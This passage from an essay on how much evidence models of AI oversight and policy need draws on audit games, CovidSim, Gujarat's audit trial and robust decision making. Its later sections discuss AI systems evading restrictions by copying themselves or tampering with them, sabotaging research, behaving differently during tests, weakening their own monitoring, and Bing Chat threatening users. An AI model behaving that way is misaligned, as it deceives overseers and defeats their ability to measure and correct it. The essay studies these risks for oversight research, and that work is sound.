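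Even with the inputs varied, neither scenario's range of outcomes captured the UK's actual deaths well, and in both, the simulated epidemic took off too slowly. A sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs that researchers vary, within the ranges they choose, so it can't show the effect of a process that the model leaves out. In this case, the assumed start of the epidemic was probably also too late.

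### Did events confirm the projections?

The most famous projection, half a million deaths, assumed that the country did nothing, so it cannot be compared with what happened. Edeling and colleagues also point out that Report 9 did not claim to predict how many people would die in the following months. Its main message was that the government would have to combine several measures, and that inaction would be disastrous.

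Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, reran CovidSim to reconstruct what policymakers could have known in March. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* highlights their finding that, without a vaccine, none of the proposed mitigation strategies would have kept predicted deaths below 200,000. In their preprint, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, they found that the model would have forecast later events well with a higher initial infection rate. Ackland, one of the researchers, called the model "remarkably accurate" in hindsight because infections fell during the lockdown and rose again afterward, as it had predicted.

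The fall and rise are weak evidence, since almost any epidemic model would predict them. The match after raising the infection rate partly reflects calibration. It would be a real test if researchers had estimated the rate from the first weeks of the epidemic and then compared the forecast with later months, much as climate scientists judge old models using actual emissions. Assuming that the epidemic started earlier would also have increased the predicted deaths by a given date, so researchers can't tell from that total alone which assumption was wrong.

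When a forecast persuades a government to act, the conditions it assumed no longer hold, and researchers need another model to estimate what would have happened otherwise. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* compares simulations of the epidemics in 74 countries with the actual school closures and with all schools open. Its central estimates of the closures' effect on deaths range from a 73% reduction in Thailand to a 7% increase in the UK. Only the simulations with the actual closures can be checked against real deaths.

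The same will be true of warnings about AI. If a model predicts a disaster without regulation and the government then regulates, the absence of a disaster is hardly evidence for or against the model. Researchers can still test predictions about the steps between a policy and its outcome. For CovidSim, they could measure how much people's contacts fall when a government orders social distancing, and for an oversight model, how many more safety tests developers run after a rule takes effect.

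### Measuring how people change their minds

Modelers of public opinion especially need such measurements because they have found many rules that can split a population into opposing camps. In some models, people mostly talk to those who already agree with them and pick up more arguments for their own side. In others, people move away from opinions they dislike. These rules can produce similar divisions but lead to opposite conclusions about whether personalized social media feeds make the divisions worse.

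Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, tested one such rule in two stages. In their model, each agent holds arguments for and against something, and its opinion depends on the balance between them. Agents pass arguments to one another and more readily accept those that fit their existing opinion. A parameter sets the strength of this bias.

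The evidence came from a survey experiment about six technologies for generating electricity, which recorded how arguments changed individuals' attitudes. Banisch and Shamon had earlier used these changes to estimate the strength of the bias, and found that a model with the bias explained the changes better than previous models did. They then simulated whole populations, and the strength that best reproduced the spread of opinions in the survey was compatible with their earlier estimate.

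This is much better evidence for the agents' rule than the population curve was for Artificial Anasazi. The bias that best fitted the whole population could have been far stronger or weaker than the bias measured in individuals, which would have counted against the rule. But in the AI race experiment, the researchers only fitted the strength of copying to the overall results.

The test still has weaknesses. To match the survey, Banisch and Shamon had to add an outside source of balanced arguments, and the model matched best when this source had about as much influence as other people. Both kinds of data also came from the same experiment, which measured how people respond to arguments but not how they pass them on. A stricter test would keep both settings fixed and predict opinions on a new topic.

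### Matching several patterns at once

Modelers often can't measure a rule directly, especially when the people who followed it lived 800 years ago. They can instead require a model to reproduce several different patterns, which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues call pattern-oriented modeling. The economists Paul Windrum, Giorgio Fagiolo and Alessio Moneta describe a related method, in which modelers base the agents' rules on evidence about individuals and then keep only the parameter values that reproduce several known facts about the economy.

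A model with the wrong rules that has a 30% chance of matching any one pattern has less than a 1% chance of matching four independent patterns. The numbers of households in the years 1100 and 1101 are practically the same pattern. Where the households lived is a different pattern, and it could help show whether families chose the nearest plot or the best one. Axtell and colleagues compared maps and found that their model reproduced the population's gradual move northward, although its accuracy about particular settlements varied from year to year.

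A model of audits can be tested against several patterns from the Gujarat experiment. A model in which auditors overlook violations at random could match the share of false reports under the old rules with one adjustable parameter. But it would not explain why auditors reported so many readings just below the legal limit, or why the same audit firms reported more pollution under the new rules. A model in which auditors weigh future business from the factory against the risk of getting caught might explain both. A modeler could fit it to the share of false reports and see whether it reproduces the other two patterns without further adjustment.

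## Which evidence suits which use of a model

The evidence that a model of AI oversight needs depends on what people want to do with it, as with other models. Schelling showed that mild preferences can produce segregation without needing data from any city. The economists who predicted school attendance in Mexico wanted to know how much a subsidy would achieve, so they needed data from families they had left out when fitting their model.

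### Five uses

To show that an outcome is possible, a modeler needs a correct derivation or program and assumptions that could all hold at once. A single example refutes the claim that something can't happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens.

Using a model to explain an outcome also requires evidence that the proposed mechanism operated, preferably from observing individuals, and that rival explanations fit less well. The Artificial Anasazi model matched the population curve of the valley it simulated, but a simple count of fertile plots matched it nearly as well.

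Predicting the direction of an effect requires evidence about every assumption that could reverse or cancel it, but not accurate parameters. In the audit game, a larger fine reduces skipping if the regulator audits at a constant rate, but not if it audits less whenever audits find nothing. Someone asking whether a larger fine would help should therefore study the regulator's budget before the companies' costs.

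A model's estimate of the size of an effect can depend on everything in the model. Relying on that estimate requires at least measured inputs and an out-of-sample test under conditions close to those in which the model will be used. The error in that test must be small enough for the decision at hand.

A rule needs evidence for the direction or size of any effect it relies on. It also needs evidence about how companies will adapt once they know the rule, which was Lucas's point. A safety claim needs direct tests for failure. To be 95% confident that supervision fails less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 independent trials without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. To be equally confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. The trials must also resemble real use, including any attempts by the AI system to evade supervision.

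NASA bases its minimum levels of evidence partly on a model's criticality, meaning the consequences of the decision the model informs and how much the model influences it. By that standard, a regulation game could have enough evidence behind it for use in a seminar but far too little for setting a fine.

The table places the earlier cases under their main use, though people have put several of them to more than one.

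| Use | Case | Evidence it has | Evidence it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Schelling's segregation model | A simple program that anyone can rerun | Nothing for this use; the history of real neighborhoods for explaining a city |
| Possibility | *The Two Genie Game* | Machine-checked proofs, four families of curves | Whether users notice and remember failures |
| Possibility | Axelrod's metanorms | An independent rebuild, in which the norm usually collapsed later | Observations of any real group |
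| Mechanism | Artificial Anasazi | Climate and household records | How families chose where to live |
| Mechanism | Model of biased opinions | Measured changes in individuals' attitudes | A test on a new topic |
| Mechanism | AI race model | An experiment in which its first predictions failed | A test of the revised model on new data, and data from companies |
| Mechanism | Human approver who tires | A derivation from assumed fatigue | Measured fatigue |
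| Direction | Audit game | Laboratory tests, which contradict its prediction about fines | How real regulators adjust their audits |
| Direction | Regulation games | Algebra, simulations, choices by language models | Real payoffs and human choices |
| Direction | Simulated firms that game the rules | Official statistics for some inputs | Observations of how firms cheat |
| Direction | Tax evasion model | A randomized trial in Denmark, which led to a correction | Random assignment of people to kinds of income |
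| Direction | Game for training a solver and an auditor | One training run for each version | Runs that change only the punishment |
| Size | Climate models | Physics, and forecasts scored against later temperatures | Equally good support for regional rainfall |
| Size | School attendance model | A test on families left out of the fitting | Accurate predictions for boys |
| Size | AI Futures Model | Public code, some measured inputs | The measured effect of each new AI model on research speed |
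| Rule or safety claim | Climate damage functions | Past weather and economic growth | Data from a much warmer world |
| Rule or safety claim | CovidSim | Reproducible results, a sensitivity analysis | Good early measurements of how people would respond |
| Rule or safety claim | Nested oversight | Win rates among 14 language models in four games | Whether steps are independent and supervised models trustworthy |
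| Rule or safety claim | Gujarat's new audit rules (a trial, not a model) | Random assignment, repeated readings | Separate tests of the four changes |

Almost every gap in the last column concerns people, institutions or conditions that nobody has observed yet, so more proofs and simulations would not fill those gaps.

### When policy can't wait

Filling these gaps takes time. The trial in Gujarat ran for two years, and an AI system tested at the start of such a trial might be obsolete by the end. There are also only a few leading developers to study, and nobody wants to allow disasters in order to collect data on them. Governments that wait for better evidence are still making a choice, usually based on officials' intuitions.

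This problem is central to a dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want strong evidence before governments act. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, 2024) argued that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit themselves heavily.

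Casper and his co-authors reply that too high a standard can stop people from collecting the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. A good record can also be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, but a shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster at each launch would still have a 39% chance of nine successes in a row.

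Casper and colleagues' main proposal separates two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. If a registration threshold is badly chosen, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork.

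The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the group gave regulators no particular role in these. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties it did not list. The article later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. Undisclosed interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

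Hiscott (2025) argues in *Smokescreen* that a thorough investigation is justified when the best theories warn of a risk. A model that shows only that a harm is possible can meet this standard, because if the model is wrong, the result is an unnecessary investigation, but such a model can't justify banning a product. Process rules such as audit requirements don't guarantee good evidence, however. Gujarat required audits, and for years the auditors hid most of the violations. A government that requires safety reports should also pay somebody to repeat some of the tests.

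### Choosing without precise numbers

A model can sometimes guide a decision even when nobody can measure its inputs precisely. Suppose the fine for skipping safety work is 10 million dollars and a company would save between 1 and 2 million by skipping it. An audit rate of 25% makes the average penalty 2.5 million, which deters the company at every value in that range. A rate of 15% makes it 1.5 million, which deters the company only if it would save less than that. A regulator that can afford the extra audits can choose 25% without finding out the exact saving.

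The calculation still relies on the untested assumption that companies compare the saving from skipping work with the average penalty. It also assumes that they know the audit rate and that audits find all skipped work. The table keeps the first assumption and changes the other two, using the shares of violations that auditors in Gujarat hid under the new and old rules.

| Assumption | Average penalty a company expects at a 25% audit rate | At a 15% audit rate |
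|---|---|---|
| Audits find everything | 2.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Auditors hide one violation in seven | 2.1 million | 1.3 million |
| Companies think audits are half as common as they are | 1.25 million | 0.75 million |
| Auditors hide two violations in three | 0.8 million | 0.5 million |

The 25% rate survives slightly unreliable auditors. With auditors like those under Gujarat's old rules, it deters nobody in the range.

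Robust decision making turns this kind of check into a method. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) reports that RAND uses it for water planning, energy and coastal protection, which are areas of "deep uncertainty", where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, what an action will lead to and how likely each result is. Analysts start with candidate policies and run a model under hundreds of combinations of assumptions to find the conditions in which each policy fails. They then improve the policies and compare what the extra protection costs. Conventional analysts instead settle on a forecast first and then look for the best policy.

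The analysts would find that the 25% audit rate stops covering the whole range when audits catch less than 80% of skipped work, because 25% of 10 million, multiplied by 80%, is exactly 2 million. The regulator could then repeat a sample of its audits and announce in advance that it will audit more often if the catch rate falls below 80%. If the catch rate were 60%, it would have to audit slightly more than a third of the time.

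*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this thinking to AI companies. The leading developers already have internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but other organizations can't see how a company would decide what to do in a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file if-then plans for the same scenarios. People who disagree about how likely a scenario is can still state what they would do if it happened. An organization that failed to act on its declared trigger could forfeit a bond. The registry would also let modelers compare what companies had promised with what they did.

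Robust decision making also has limits. Analysts can't test a policy against a future they didn't think to include. And if they include enough bad futures, every policy fails in at least one. For instance, no audit rate works on a company that ignores penalties. Someone still has to judge which futures are likely enough, or bad enough, to be worth guarding against.

### Can a model cover human extinction?

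For the most serious risk, there may be no model that is both realistic enough to be informative and simple enough to analyze. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) raise this possibility in *Extinction Risks from AI*, which studies the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a model would have to contain to be useful for evaluating a common argument for it.

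Their analogy is a rocket that points straight at the Moon. If someone argues that it will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a motionless Moon can't show whether the argument is right. The argument about AI is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take the world apart for resources, that people need that world to survive, and that restrictions would fail against a sufficiently powerful system. Kovarik's group derives five conditions for an informative model:

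1. Its makers have at least tried to represent reality reasonably accurately.
2. The things people care about, such as happiness, are not basic elements of the model. If the AI system simply chooses between actions labeled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of defining them.
3. The AI system can change or dismantle almost any part of its environment.
4. Some outcome in the model represents human extinction.
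5. The AI system has at least one way around restrictions. It might act through people or organizations, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are part of its environment, or use something its designers did not know about.

A rigorous theoretical result also requires that an outstanding team of experts be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Experts can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world. Each of the five conditions seems to make such an analysis harder, and experiments might require building ever more powerful AI. Kovarik's group concludes that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

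The audit game fails most of these conditions. It represents harm by a single number and contains nothing that can be taken apart and no population that can die out. It can still help a regulator compare audit rates, but more evidence about audits would not make it a model of extinction.

Kovarik and colleagues offer some replies themselves. Researchers could split the question into parts that simpler models can handle, or run experiments in environments that are too complex to solve. The hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimization, which may not be achievable. Kovarik and colleagues have not proved that every model meeting the conditions is too complex, but they suspect so because each condition adds complexity.

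For people who work on oversight, the most useful reply is probably to split the question into parts. A developer can study whether a particular system can tamper with a particular restriction without settling the whole argument. But the answers are hard to combine. In nested oversight, the success rates of two separate steps were consistent with an overall success rate anywhere between zero and 43%. Partial results about extinction could leave a similarly wide range unless researchers also study how the parts affect one another.

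### What researchers can observe by late 2026

Some evidence now comes from people who supervise AI agents in their daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, held in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched agents while they worked, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. They put more effort into setting limits and planning beforehand, and into reviewing the finished code. Some trusted an agent's plan as an account of what it had done, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. How much they checked depended on the task. One developer read every line of code for serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

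These interviews bear on the assumption that a supervisor inspects everything at the same rate and catches the errors. They suggest that a model should at least let the inspection rate vary with the task and include the work done before the agent starts. But we can't estimate an inspection rate from 17 interviews, and twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' company. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers watched so little because they gave agents small tasks, so the pattern may not hold for agents that work alone for hours.

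Models also tend to treat a supervisor's ability as fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this ability declines because people who rely on automation get less practice at the skills they need to catch its mistakes. They draw on decades of research on automation but do not measure the decline in people who supervise AI agents. An employer could measure it by planting known errors in agents' work and recording how many of them the same people catch each month.

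*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It proposes 14 measures related to the automation of AI research, two of which are especially relevant to oversight models. One is the share of AI-generated code and analyses that contain defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed them. A company could use this to test the assumption that more review lets fewer errors through, but it would have to choose the level of review at random. If it gave the riskiest code the closest review, closely reviewed code might have the most defects.

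The other measure counts incidents in which AI systems try to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. This count could test a model's assumption about how often such attempts occur. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be far too low because AI systems could evade detection. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents. If its monitoring catches half of all incidents, there were about 40, and if it catches a tenth, there were about 200. Chan and colleagues also propose experiments in which a company instructs an AI system to attempt sabotage and records how often its monitoring detects the attempt. The company could use that rate to correct the count, though instructed sabotage may be easier to detect than sabotage an AI system attempts on its own.

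Chan and colleagues note that several companies already publish the results of tests for misaligned behavior in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Disclosing incidents from real use is more sensitive because it could reveal vulnerabilities and damage confidence in a company's products, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting. Disclosed incidents could test the assumption, shared by most of the supervision models, that the supervised system can't alter its supervisor. A single confirmed case of an agent weakening its own monitoring would count against that assumption. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many incidents the company missed or left out.

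Outside evaluators now work within some AI companies, and they could test the assumption that audits find and report violations. The value of their findings depends on how much the company lets them see and whether it can withhold unfavorable results, so their reports should state both. Researchers could plant flaws, as in the proposed trial of AI auditors, to measure how much the evaluators miss. They could also compare the embedded evaluators' findings with those of evaluators who have less access, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

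A weakness of all these sources of data is that the companies under study supply much of the information or control access to it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, compare the problem to Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and changed how the cars ran during them. An AI system can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. A modeler who estimates evasion from such tests will then underestimate it, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. Companies may also publish only flattering measurements.

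Gasser and colleagues recommend several evaluators with different incentives, regular checks of whether a measure still tracks what it should, and an expiry date for every major evaluation method. They also cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release lags behind testing before release. Better monitoring would let modelers check whether test results carry over to ordinary use. Companies could help by agreeing before each measurement to publish the result, whatever it is.

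### What modelers could publish

Before better data arrive, modelers can list their assumptions next to their main result and mark which ones have evidence behind them. A reader of the audit game would then see that nobody has measured whether AI companies know the audit rate. Modelers could also state how wrong each untested assumption would have to be to change the conclusion, as with the 80% catch rate in the example above.

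NASA's standard offers a pattern for the rest. It has 43 requirements, and the people responsible for a model must give a reason for each one they don't meet. It distinguishes between a model's intended use, its permissible use (the purposes NASA formally allows), and its actual use. Before using a model for something new, engineers assess whether it is good enough for that purpose. NASA's companion handbook (2025) adds an appendix on use statements and guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

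A use statement for the audit game might read as follows:

- Permissible use: choosing between audit rates of 15% and 25% for companies that know the rate.
- Not for: estimating how many companies skip safety work, or how much harm results.
- Tested so far: the algebra and the code. No observations of AI companies.
- Registered prediction: when the rate rises from 15% to 25%, the share of companies that skip the work falls by at least ten percentage points. A smaller fall counts as a failure.
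- Review date: one year from now, or sooner if the audit method changes.

The ten points are invented, and the authors would have to derive their own figure from the model. They should deposit a dated prediction before the regulator changes anything.

Held-out data are hard to obtain because most records of AI oversight are confidential. An embedded evaluator could keep some of a company's records sealed, run the modelers' finished program on them and publish only the errors. The evaluator should set aside the records for the newest AI systems, because people will use the model to make decisions about systems newer than those in the data. A random sample would test only how well the model describes systems like those already in the data.
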